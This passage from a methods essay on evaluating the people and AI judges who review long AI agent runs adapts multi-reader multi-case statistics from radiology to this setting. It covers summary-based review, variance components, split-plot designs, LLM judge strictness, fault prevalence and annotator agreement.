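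For a 400-step run, the method could summarize each of the 40 windows in a paragraph, then condense the paragraphs into a single page. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes a folder in window 17. If that window's paragraph mentions the deletion 80% of the time, and the page keeps it in 60% of those cases, the rater will read about it 48% of the time. A rater who opened four windows at random would see the deletion only 10% of the time. The summary is much better than random sampling, but it still omits more than half of such faults, and a second rater who reads the same page cannot recover them.

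The method does worse with the parcel whose weight appears in pounds in window 5 and in kilograms in window 30. Each paragraph covers a single window, where the unit looks like a routine detail. If each paragraph independently has a 20% chance of including the unit, both units reach the second stage in 4% of runs. Asking the model to record every amount with its unit would solve this particular problem, but the evaluator has to think of it in advance.

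Links from each sentence of a summary to the original steps let a rater check what the summary says, but don't help the rater notice steps it omits. A summary can reduce this problem by also listing what the agent looked for and failed to find. One participant in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues preferred the checklist for this reason, and found that the other displays conveyed confidence in the result when there was little basis for it. The rater can also spend some time on windows that the summary doesn't mention.

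An evaluator who keeps both the paragraphs and the final page can find where a fault disappeared. If the deletion appears in window 17's paragraph but not on the page, the second stage needs work. If it appears on the page and the rater still passed the run, a better summary may not help.

### What to record about each rater

Most evaluators cannot track raters' eyes, but review software can record which windows a rater opened and in what order, and which lines were on screen and for how long. It can also record whether the rater expanded a hidden result or followed a link. Raters can mark any step that makes them suspicious, even if they later decide it is harmless.

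| What the log shows about the faulty step | Likely type of miss | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| It was never on the screen | Search error | A different choice of windows, or a list of unopened ones |
| It was on the screen too briefly to read | Search or recognition error | More time, shorter windows or highlighting |
| It was on the screen long enough to read, but the rater did not mark it | Any of the three | A second rater, or a question about that step |
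| The rater marked it and then passed the run | Decision error | More context or a clearer rule |

Williams and Drew point out that a reader can make a search error by never opening the right slice or by opening it and looking at the wrong part of it. An ordinary log can identify only the first case. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as reading a step, just as radiology researchers have to decide what counts as coverage. At four words a second, a 600-word window takes two and a half minutes to read, so a rater who closed it after five seconds can't have read much of it. A long time is harder to interpret, because the rater may have been studying the step or doing something else.

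The marks are therefore better evidence of a decision error than the times. Asking for marks may make raters more careful than usual. An evaluator could check this by requesting marks on a random half of the runs and comparing detection rates between the two halves.

When an AI rater requests windows one at a time, the evaluator can use the log of requests to find search errors. The time the rater spends means little, so the evaluator can instead ask it to list suspicious steps before it gives a verdict. If the rater receives the whole run at once, the log will show that it opened everything, even if most of the text had no effect on its verdict.

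## Separating differences between raters, cases and views

A log of what a rater read can help explain why that rater missed a particular fault, but it is a poor guide to how other raters would have done, or how the same rater would do on other runs. In the lung-scan experiment with 13 radiologists, the weakest found fewer than a third of the nodules. With only two or three participants, the estimate of how well radiologists find nodules would have depended heavily on who took part. It would also have depended on which scans the researchers picked.

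Multi-reader multi-case analysis treats both raters and cases as random samples and estimates how much the result would change if someone repeated the study with new raters and cases. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) gives three sources of this change: cases differ in difficulty, raters differ in skill, and raters differ in which cases they find hard, depending on their training and what they have seen before. Statisticians call the third source the *interaction* between raters and cases. The variance from each source is a *variance component*.

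### The precision of an average score

Suppose that several raters read the same agent runs in full and score the quality of each run from 1 to 5, with decimals allowed. A simple model treats every score as an overall average plus three independent amounts: one for the run, one for the rater, and one for that combination of rater and run. If R raters each judge the same C cases, the average of all the scores has

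variance = case variance/C + rater variance/R + interaction variance/(RC).

Each component is divided by its number of independent draws, which is C for cases, R for raters and RC for combinations. The *standard error* is the square root of the sum of the results. In about 95% of studies, the average falls within two standard errors of the value that unlimited raters and cases would give.

Suppose the components are 0.10 for cases, 0.01 for raters and 0.10 for the interaction.

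| Runs | Raters | Variance from runs | Variance from raters | Variance from interaction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 0.057 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | 0.0001 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.046 |

Doubling either the runs or the raters takes 1,000 scores, but doubling the raters reduces the standard error more. The raters differ from each other much less than the runs do, but they cause most of the uncertainty because there are only five of them. With five raters, the standard error cannot fall below 0.045, however many runs they read.

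An evaluator who treated the 500 scores in the first row as independent would divide the total variance of 0.21 by 500, take the square root and get a standard error of 0.020, about a third of the correct figure. Suppose the agent's average quality exactly matched a target of 3.5. With this standard error, the usual 5% test would wrongly show a difference from the target nearly half the time.

The evaluator has to estimate the variance components from the data, and a few raters give only a rough idea of how much raters vary. Even if five raters read so many runs that each rater's average was known exactly, the true rater variance could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about eight times the estimate.

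If the same five people will do all the future reviewing, the evaluation doesn't need to generalise to new raters. The evaluator can treat the five as *fixed* and leave out the rater variance, which reduces the standard error in the first row to 0.035, but the result then applies only to them. If the evaluator instead treats the runs as fixed and the raters as random, the standard error is 0.047 and the result applies only to those 100 runs.

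Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a study whose conclusions should extend to other readers and cases. With fewer, they suggest treating the readers as fixed. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of 51 studies, found a median of six readers, just above that minimum.

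### The view as another source of variance

A mammography study normally uses standard views, such as the oblique view, and its result applies to those views, so the usual analysis has no separate term for the view. An evaluator who picks a ten-step window from a 400-step run, however, could have picked many others, and another window might have led to a different score.

Suppose each of the five raters now reads one randomly chosen excerpt from each of the 100 runs, and the choice of excerpt adds a variance of 0.08. If all five read the same excerpt of a run, the 100 excerpts add 0.08/100 = 0.0008 to the variance, and the standard error rises from 0.057 to 0.063. Recruiting more raters to read the same excerpts would not reduce this added variance. If each rater reads a different excerpt, the 500 excerpts add only 0.08/500 = 0.00016, and the standard error is 0.058.

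Giving each rater a different excerpt makes the average more precise but the disagreements harder to interpret. If one rater scores a run 4 and another scores it 2, they may have different standards, or one may have seen a worse part of the run. An evaluator who assumes their standards differ might spend money on training them when showing them more of the run would work better.

The evaluator can separate the two explanations by having some raters share excerpts. For each run, the evaluator draws three excerpts. Two raters read the first, two others read the second, and the remaining rater reads the third. The pairings change from run to run, as in these examples:

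| Run | Excerpt A | Excerpt B | Excerpt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raters 1 and 2 | Raters 3 and 4 | Rater 5 |
| 2 | Raters 1 and 3 | Raters 2 and 5 | Rater 4 |
| 3 | Raters 2 and 4 | Raters 1 and 5 | Rater 3 |

Two raters who read the same excerpt can differ only because of the rater and interaction components. The average squared difference between their scores is 2 × (0.01 + 0.10) = 0.22. For two raters who read different excerpts of the same run, it is 2 × (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 0.38. Half the gap between these figures is 0.08, the variance due to the excerpt. Over 100 runs, the evaluator could compare 200 pairs of scores from shared excerpts with 800 pairs from different excerpts.

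This arrangement is almost as precise as one in which no raters share an excerpt, with a standard error of 0.059 rather than 0.058. Changing the pairings matters because if raters 1 and 2 always shared an excerpt and happened to have similar standards, the excerpt would seem to affect their ratings more than it does.

Real assignments are often incomplete because raters fall ill or skip runs. Wen and Gallas (2023), in *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs*, show how to estimate the reader, case and interaction components when not every reader reads every case. They compare how well statistical models fit the data with and without each source of variation. They developed the method for medical measurements made under two conditions, so an evaluator would have to add a term for the excerpt.

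### A bias that every view shares

All these calculations assume that the excerpts give the right answer on average. Suppose every excerpt comes from the end of a run, when the agent is tidying up and writing its report, and that this makes scores 0.3 points too high. Adding raters would make the evaluator more confident in the average without correcting it. A study with 1,000 raters and 10,000 runs would have a standard error of about 0.005, but its average would still be 0.3 points too high.

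Agreement between raters would not reveal the problem. Everyone who watched the robot hand through a single camera could have agreed that it had grasped the object. The design with shared excerpts would not reveal it either, because it measures differences between excerpts, and these all mislead in the same direction.

The evaluator needs some evidence from outside the usual views. The simplest way to get it is to have raters score a random subset of the runs in full and compare those scores with the ones from excerpts. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs, 50 full readings would estimate the bias with a standard error of about 0.07, ignoring differences between raters. That is enough to detect a bias of 0.3 points but not one of 0.05. The comparison also assumes that a rater given the full run reads it, which the last section gave some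 reason to doubt.

### Comparing two conditions

Evaluators often want to compare two ways of showing a run, such as four windows or a one-page summary. Radiologists compare two kinds of scan in much the same way, usually by the AUC. An AUC depends on how a rater orders pairs of cases, so it is not a simple average of one score per case. The Obuchowski–Rockette model, one of the standard methods, works with one AUC for each rater under each condition. As Hillis and Schartz set it out, the estimated AUC of rater j under condition i is

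θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The overall average |
| τᵢ | The effect of condition i, which the study aims to measure |
| Rⱼ | How much better or worse rater j is than the average rater under both conditions |
| (τR)ᵢⱼ | How much condition i helps or hinders rater j in particular |
| εᵢⱼ | Error due to the particular cases and to the rater's own inconsistency |

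The error terms are not independent, because everyone judges the same cases. If the study happens to include many difficult runs, every AUC will tend to be low. The model describes this with three covariances, each measuring how far two errors tend to move together:

| Covariance | Raters | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cov₁ | Same | Different |
| Cov₂ | Different | Same |
| Cov₃ | Different | Different |

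Cov₁ and Cov₂ should be at least as large as Cov₃, since errors that share a rater or a condition tend to be more strongly correlated. One way to estimate the covariances is the *jackknife*, which leaves out one case at a time and recalculates every AUC to see which AUCs change together.

With R raters, the difference between the two conditions' average AUCs has

variance = (2/R) × [σ²_τR + σ²_ε − Cov₁ + (R − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)],

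where σ²_τR and σ²_ε are the variances of the fourth and fifth terms of the model. The variance of Rⱼ does not appear, because a rater who is generally good or bad is so under both conditions and cancels out of the comparison. Cov₁ enters with a minus sign for a similar reason. If a hard set of runs lowers the same rater's AUC under both conditions, the difference between them changes less.

The last part of the formula limits how much extra raters can help. For example, if σ²_τR is 0.0005, σ²_ε is 0.0015, and the three covariances are 0.0007, 0.0006 and 0.0004, the standard error is 0.029 with five raters, 0.025 with ten and 0.023 with 20. Adding raters can never bring it below 0.020, because some runs favour windows and others favour summaries, and extra raters do not change which runs are in the study. Doubling the number of runs would roughly halve σ²_ε and the covariances, so five raters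 with twice as many runs would reach 0.023, about the same as 20 raters with the original runs.

Hillis and Schartz analyze data from a comparison of two MRI methods for detecting tears in the aorta. Five radiologists read both kinds of image for 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear. The average AUC was 0.941 for one method and 0.897 for the other. The 95% interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.088, so the data were compatible with a large advantage or none. They then calculate how many patients a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

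| Readers | Patients needed | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 | More than 12,000 |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

The total work is almost the same between five and eight readers, so the choice depends on whether readers or patients are harder to find. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. Generalising to both other readers and other patients also requires more patients. With five readers, the study would need only 126 patients if its conclusions applied to those readers alone, or 166 if they applied to those patients alone.

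### Fully crossed and split-plot designs

The designs so far have been *fully crossed*, meaning every rater judges every case. In a *split-plot* design, the evaluator divides the raters and cases into groups, and each group of raters judges only its own cases. When the study compares two conditions, the raters still judge their cases under both.

Splitting is often more efficient. In the earlier example of scores for whole runs, the components are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.10. If ten raters can each read 50 runs, every row of the table has a total of 500 scores.

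| Groups | Raters in each group | Runs in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully crossed) | 10 | 50 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 5 | 100 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 2 | 250 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 1 | 500 | 0.037 |

A tenth opinion on one run adds less than a first opinion on a new run. But if each run has only one rater and a rater's average is low, the evaluator can't easily tell whether that rater was strict or had worse runs. Gallas suggests at least three readers for each case, to measure how readers vary, and at least 20 cases of each class (diseased and healthy) for each reader.

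*Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* (Chen, Gong and Gallas, 2018) proves that the same advantage holds for comparisons of AUCs. With the same number of readers and readings, the split-plot design is more precise than the fully crossed one, but it needs more cases with a verified diagnosis. In an example with 20 readers from *Reducing the number of reader interpretations in MRMC studies* (2009), each reader would read 132 cases instead of 200. The investigators would have to verify 264 cases instead of 200, which is what two groups with 132 cases each would require. This saving in readings assumes a difference of 0.05 between two correlations, which correspond to Cov₂ and Cov₃ divided by the error variance. If the difference were zero, the returns from adding readers would not diminish, and splitting would save much less or nothing.

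The VIPER study tested the design with real mammograms from women with dense breasts. Twenty readers, in four groups of five, compared film with digital images. Gallas compares one part of the study, in which 11% of the cases were cancers, to a fully crossed design with the same number of readers.

| | Split-plot | Fully crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per reader | 174 | 338 |
| Cancers in total | 80 | 30 |
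| Cancer-free cases in total | 308 | 308 |
| Standard error of AUC | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Standard error of sensitivity | 0.038 | 0.056 |
| Standard error of specificity | 0.040 | 0.039 |

The AUC estimate was much more precise in the split-plot study, but that study also had more than twice as many cancers, which would by itself improve precision. Specificity gives a fairer comparison because both designs had 308 cancer-free cases. Each reader in the split-plot study read half as many of these cases, yet the specificity estimate was practically as precise.

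Giving each condition its own raters is usually a worse choice, because differences between raters no longer cancel out. For the aorta study, Hillis and Schartz calculated that a design of this kind would need 20 readers and 2,700 readings, compared with eight readers and 2,144 readings in the fully crossed design, for about the same number of patients. Sometimes separate raters are unavoidable because few people are trained to read both kinds of image. *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI in Women* used the same four readers to compare two kinds of mammogram, but two separate groups of four to compare mammography with MRI.

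Split-plot data can be analyzed with more than one method. In *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs*, Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis (2012) compared three analyses in simulations. All three had nearly the same chance of detecting a real difference and kept false positives close to the intended rate.

For AI evaluations, the cost of splitting depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. New agent runs are usually cheap to produce, so it makes sense to spread the raters over many runs when measuring average quality. To measure a detection rate or an AUC, the evaluator must also know which runs are faulty, and a full expert review of each extra run may cost more than the readings saved by adding that run.

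### When the same people rate many items

Developers commonly collect three to five human ratings for each item in an AI evaluation. The same person often rates many items, but developers commonly analyse the items as if each had a separate set of raters. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters.

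In the earlier example, if each of the 500 scores had come from a different person, the rater variance would have contributed 0.01/500 instead of 0.01/5, and the standard error would have been 0.035. Only five people did the scoring, so the true standard error was 0.057, and an analysis that assumed 500 different raters would greatly understate it.

Pandita and colleagues used a dataset in which the same 123 people had rated the safety of 350 conversations with an AI system. They repeatedly drew random samples of conversations and raters from it. In each sample, they compared two imaginary AI models, one whose ratings resembled the human ones and one with 30% of its ratings scrambled. They then calculated a *p-value*, which is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large between the models. They ran the simulation in two versions, one with the same sampled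 people rating every conversation and one with new people drawn for each conversation.

With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the program ignored who had rated what, and 0.045 when it took this into account. Taking it into account also raised the best number of raters per conversation from 40 to 100 for a measure that compares how human and AI ratings are distributed over the possible answers. The real optimum could be higher, because 100 was the largest number tested.

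They also tested online comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. For the same measure, keeping track of the batches raised the best number of raters per comment from nine to 20 and the number of ratings needed to detect the difference from 500 to 1,000. For accuracy, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500, but one rater per comment remained the best choice. An evaluation may well need more ratings, then, without needing more raters per item.

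The recommendation of 100 raters also depends on how the simulated model's failures were distributed. With 1,000 ratings in total, 100 raters per conversation allows only ten conversations. Ten were enough in the simulation because the scrambled ratings were spread at random across all conversations. A real model that fails on only one unusual kind of conversation might not fail in any of those ten.

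### AI judges as a sample of raters

AI models can read far more cases than people can, which makes a fully crossed design easy. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI models each scored the same 977 Brazilian student essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The project, including a second set of essays in English and several checks, took about 110,000 model calls and cost about $460.

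| Source of variance | Component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge and essay together | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated calls | 1,877 | 7.8% |
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Judge and topic together | 245 | 1.0% |

On average, the most lenient judge scored essays 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest scored them 189 points below. Yet every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Taking the same number of points off every essay doesn't change a correlation, so a developer who chose judges by correlation alone would not notice the difference in strictness.

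Trained people's average scores were much closer together. On the English essays, each scored by two people, their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the AI judges' averages spanned 15% to 33%. Some of this gap is expected because there were 11 judges and only two people, and a larger group tends to have a wider range. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the AI judges.

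Because the judges vary so much, counting repeated calls to one model as separate raters would be a mistake. The table below uses Sunkavalli's components to estimate the standard error of the average score for 100 new essays, leaving out the two small topic components.

| Judges | Calls per essay for each judge | Standard error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 |
| 1 | 5 | 65 |
| 5 | 1 | 31 |
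| 12 | 1 | 22 |

Calling one judge five times costs as much as calling five judges once each, but it barely reduces the error. Repeated calls average out only the variation between calls, which was already small. The judge's strictness and its tendency to overrate or underrate particular essays are the same in every call. Nine of the 12 judges were consistent enough by Sunkavalli's standard after one call, and the other three needed two.

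Much of the variation between calls came from a setting called *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Sunkavalli used 0.7, a common value, and found that it accounted for between 38% and 100% of this variation. With the temperature at zero, one of the judges gave identical scores every time. An analysis that treated 100 calls to that judge at that setting as 100 raters would greatly underestimate the error.

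The formula also assumes that the judges are a random sample, but the different models are not. Six of the 12 judges came from Anthropic and scored essays 126 points below the human scores on average, while the other six averaged 50 points below. Five models from one company might therefore give a misleading idea of how much AI judges vary. Their errors may also coincide, which matters when an evaluator combines their verdicts. Choosing judges from several developers helps, but they still can't be drawn at random because nobody has a list of all possible AI judges.

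Many developers intend to use one particular judge, so they can treat it as fixed. If they only want to know which of two agents is better, a judge that is equally strict with both will rank them correctly, much as Rⱼ cancels out of the Obuchowski–Rockette comparison. Strictness matters more when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on one judge's scores. Adjusting that judge's scores using 100 human-marked essays reduced this to 10%, but 16% of the essays then passed when they should have failed.

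A developer can change a hosted judge at any time. The average score Claude Sonnet gave fell by 133 points between versions 4.5 and 4.6, so a user who switched midway would have seen scores drop sharply for essays that had not changed. Sunkavalli suggests keeping a set of essays and scoring it again with each new version. Twenty essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes in the study, while the smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Newer models may be more or less strict than these.

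Sunkavalli's judges read whole essays, so the components include no effect of the view. This effect is easier to measure with an AI judge, because a fresh copy does not remember an earlier reading. An evaluator can give one judge the same excerpt twice, in separate calls, and then a different excerpt of the same run. The differences between the first two scores show how much the judge varies by itself, and any extra difference comes from the excerpt. A human rater would probably remember the run, which is why the VIPER readers waited at least 27 days between sessions.

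## Choosing the test cases and establishing the right answers

After settling on the number of raters and runs, an evaluator has to decide which runs to include and what counts as the right answer for each. Both choices depend on why a run is hard to judge, which may be because its fault is subtle or because the fault is in a part of the output the raters don't see.

### Two reasons a case can be hard

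The results don't show which of the two reasons explains a missed fault. To find out, the evaluator can have raters judge the same run from a fuller view. Suppose ten raters see four windows of each run, ten others see the whole run, and both groups flag about 10% of sound runs.

| Faulty run | Flagged from four windows | Flagged from the whole run | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | The fault lies outside the four windows |
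| B | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | The fault is subtle |
| C | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | The fault is easy to see but hard to find among 400 steps |

Raters with four windows flag run A no more often than they flag a sound run, so those windows probably contain no sign of the fault. Better windows would help with A, while B needs more skilled raters or a clearer rule. With ten raters in each group, a difference of one or two verdicts could easily be chance, so the comparison works better for groups of similar runs than for a single run.

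Breast screening programmes similarly re-examine the earlier X-rays of women whose cancers appeared between screenings, as in the Norwegian study described earlier. *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme* (Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues, 1989) reviewed 158 such cancers. Technical or reading errors at the previous screening accounted for 26%, and more careful reading could have helped only with these. Another 58% were obvious on the new X-ray but had left no suspicious sign on the earlier one, and 16% did not show on an X-ray even at diagnosis.

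*Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* (Sechopoulos, Abbey and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dutch trial in which a panel grades these cancers as missed, present with minimal signs, or not visible. The researchers plan to calculate the radiologists' accuracy with and without the cancers that were not visible. An evaluator of agent runs could also report two detection rates. The rate for all faults matters to anyone who relies on the review, and the rate for faults visible in the output shown to raters measures how well they reviewed it.

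Some AI benchmarks leave out faults that can't be seen in the part of the output shown to raters. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by agents that search the web. It kept only failures whose critical error annotators could identify from the transcript, and used only models that show their reasoning. This makes the comparison between AI raters fair, since each has the evidence it needs. But a rater's score on these runs probably overstates how well it would do on all failed searches.

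### Why studies add faulty and difficult cases

Wolfe puts the rate of breast cancer at three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America. A study that needed 50 cancers would need about 14,000 women, and every reader might have to read all of their images. Investigators usually add diseased cases instead. In the 51 reader studies covered by *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, the medians were 48 patients with the disease and 38 without it. Investigators in eleven of the studies also selected difficult cases on purpose.

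Adding faulty cases changes the share of a rater's flags that are right, but it doesn't change the rater's detection and false-alarm rates as long as the rater behaves the same way. Suppose a rater judges 1,000 runs and flags 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones.

| Share of runs that are faulty | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
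| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

If only 1% of real runs are faulty, more than nine in ten of this rater's flags will be false alarms. A developer who tested the rater on a set where half the runs were faulty might expect nearly every flag to be worth following up. The developer can correct that expectation by estimating how common faults are in ordinary use.

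Adding difficult cases to a test can exaggerate the benefit of an aid. Suppose a new display raises the detection rate from 50% to 70% for difficult faults and from 90% to 92% for easy ones. If a fifth of real faults are difficult, the display helps by 5.6 percentage points overall. In a test where four-fifths of the faults are difficult, it appears to help by 16.4 points. The evaluator can avoid this by reporting the two groups separately, or by weighting them according to how common they are in practice.

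Choosing cases by how a particular rater did on them is riskier. If a developer collects 100 faulty runs that AI judge A missed and then tests judges A and B on them, B will almost certainly look better, even if the two are equally good overall. The US Food and Drug Administration advises against this in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images.

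### Readers behave differently in tests

People may also search differently when they expect to find more. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported that an added case seemed out of place. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer.

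| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Cancer-free cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The cancers were therefore visible, and testing these radiologists only in the laboratory would have put their miss rate at less than half their rate in the clinic. They also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, as one would expect if people flag less readily when faults are rare, but this difference was not statistically significant.

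The study's setting changed along with the prevalence, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a laboratory experiment that varied how often the target appeared. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

Other evidence suggests that radiologists read better in the clinic. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared nine radiologists' decisions on mammograms in a laboratory with the original decisions made in the clinic. On average, the clinical decisions were significantly better and varied less between radiologists. In the study by Evans and colleagues, by contrast, balanced accuracy works out to 75% in the clinic and about 80% in the laboratory.

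Readers may perform poorly in laboratory studies partly because they lack their usual information. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019) gave five radiologists 200 cases without medical histories or earlier images. The radiologists recalled between 18.5% and 34% of the women, while Australian guidelines suggest 10% at a first screening. They also knew that no real patient would be called back, which may have made them more willing to recall women.

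Someone who reviews agent runs for a living and finds a fault in one run out of 100 might therefore miss many more faults than a test in which half the runs are faulty would suggest. The evaluator could plant a few runs with known faults in the reviewer's ordinary queue, much as Evans and colleagues suggest for checking radiologists. The software would have to stop anyone from acting on a planted run. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report.

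Researchers can also collect graded scores during normal work. In the trial that Sechopoulos and colleagues describe, 21 radiologists swiped across a tablet after each case to show how suspicious it looked, and a webcam recorded the case number from the screen. The trial collected 42,215 scores. In a pilot session, scoring slowed reading by about 8%. But the researchers then had to wait up to two years to learn which women had cancer.

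A fresh copy of an AI model doesn't remember how rare faults were in earlier runs, so it can't grow used to finding none. But its instructions can still imply that something is wrong, especially if they ask which step caused the failure. A benchmark made up only of failed runs can't measure how often the model would find fault with a sound run.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) added ten successful coding runs to 47 failed ones to check for false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each marked a mistake in eight of the successful runs. GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3 marked mistakes in only four and three, but they also found no mistake in 11 and 13 of the failed runs, compared with one each for the GPT-6 models. Some of the marks on successful runs may have been real mistakes that the agent later repaired, so they may not all be false alarms.

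### What the US regulator recommends

The FDA guidance is not binding and covers only medical software, but much of it would suit tests of AI raters. It recommends drawing test cases from the population the device is meant for, for example by taking consecutive patients who fit the criteria. Extra cases that are diseased or difficult are acceptable if they belong to that population. The test cases should be separate from those the developer used to build the device.

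When readers judge the same cases under two conditions, the guidance recommends randomising the order and leaving at least four weeks between sessions. In a *crossover* design, readers judge half of the cases with the aid and the other half without it in the first session, then swap in the second. If they are more tired or more practised in one session, this affects both conditions equally. Of the 51 studies in the review, 26 left a gap between sessions (median four weeks) and 17 left none.

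Readers can also judge each case without the aid and then immediately with it. This saves time, but they may try less hard on the first verdict because they know they will get the aid next. The guidance suggests withholding the second reading for a random share of cases, and telling the reader whether there will be one only after the first verdict. An evaluator who shows raters an excerpt and then the whole run could do the same. This precaution would have made the one-view results more convincing in the tomosynthesis study whose readers soon learned to expect more images.

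Developers who repeatedly test a product on the same cases can gradually fit it to them. If cases are reused, the FDA recommends drawing them at random from a growing collection, limiting how often each one appears, and showing developers only summary results. Limiting exposure to the cases matters even more for AI raters, because a model may have been trained on a published case and its answer.

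The guidance recommends that the clinicians who decide the right answers (the reference standard) should not also be readers in the study, and that investigators report what information these clinicians had and how they resolved disagreements. Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues followed this approach. A separate expert marked the cancers using biopsy results and earlier images, neither of which the readers had, and two years of normal screening confirmed the healthy cases.

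### When annotators disagree about an agent run

Automated tests can often show that an agent run failed, though they are sometimes wrong. They rarely show which step caused the failure, so most benchmarks rely on people to read the run and identify it.

For LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues gave 294 of the runs to more than one annotator, which produced 310 pairs of answers. Both annotators named the same step in only 40.3% of the pairs, and their answers were within five steps of each other in 50.3%. In 38.1% of the pairs, the answers were more than 20 steps apart, so most of the disagreement was not about exactly where a mistake began. The annotators, all graduate students in computer science, had factual AI summaries to help them navigate the runs but no AI opinion about the cause.

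A failed run usually contains several mistakes, which makes it hard to identify the decisive one. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found 381 mistakes in 50 failed runs, an average of 7.6 per run. Each run had one decisive mistake, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. An annotator has to find the mistakes, work out which ones the agent repaired, and decide which remaining one led to the failure, and two careful people could easily differ on that last step.

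Annotators of other benchmarks agreed much more often. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs by agents that work through a computer's command line. Claude Opus 4.6 first drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. Two people then separately read each run, checked the evidence and settled on final labels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 for different labels. The formula is

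kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. With more than 100 steps to choose from, two people would rarely pick the same one by chance, so the 40.3% in LongRCA Bench corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4.

The shared draft may explain part of the gap. Suppose two annotators working alone would name the same step 40% of the time. If both start from the same draft and each independently keeps its answer in 90% of runs, both will keep it in 81%, so they will agree at least that often even if the draft is wrong. Agreement after a shared draft is weaker evidence that the labels are right than the same level of agreement between people who started from scratch.

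Run length probably explains some of it too. Zhao's runs averaged 42 steps and Zhang's 156. In Qi and colleagues' benchmark, three people annotated each run. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.91 for customer-service and similar runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. To measure the effect of a draft, an evaluator could withhold it for a random subset of runs, or insert some drafts with known mistakes and count how many of those mistakes the annotators correct.

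Benchmarks also differ in how they handle disagreement between annotators. Qi and colleagues accepted a label only if at least two of the three annotators chose it, which gave them an answer for 98.2% of the shorter runs and 91.9% of the coding runs. Dropping the rest removes some doubtful labels but probably also some of the hardest runs, so raters will tend to score higher on what remains. The effect should be small when 8% of runs drop out. If Zhang and colleagues had kept only the runs on which two annotators agreed, they would have lost about 60%. Instead, two experts examined the disagreements, and a final review excluded 60 of 1,200 runs because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support.

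Liang and colleagues assigned each run to a single annotator, who began with error locations suggested by an AI model. This saves work but makes it impossible to calculate agreement between annotators from the labels. They also asked annotators to mark a range of acceptable steps around the critical step. With GPT-5.5, their auditing method identified the exact step in 44.9% of runs and a step within the range in 58.7%. The second figure is probably more useful to an evaluator who only needs to know where to start debugging.

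### Running the agent again from the middle

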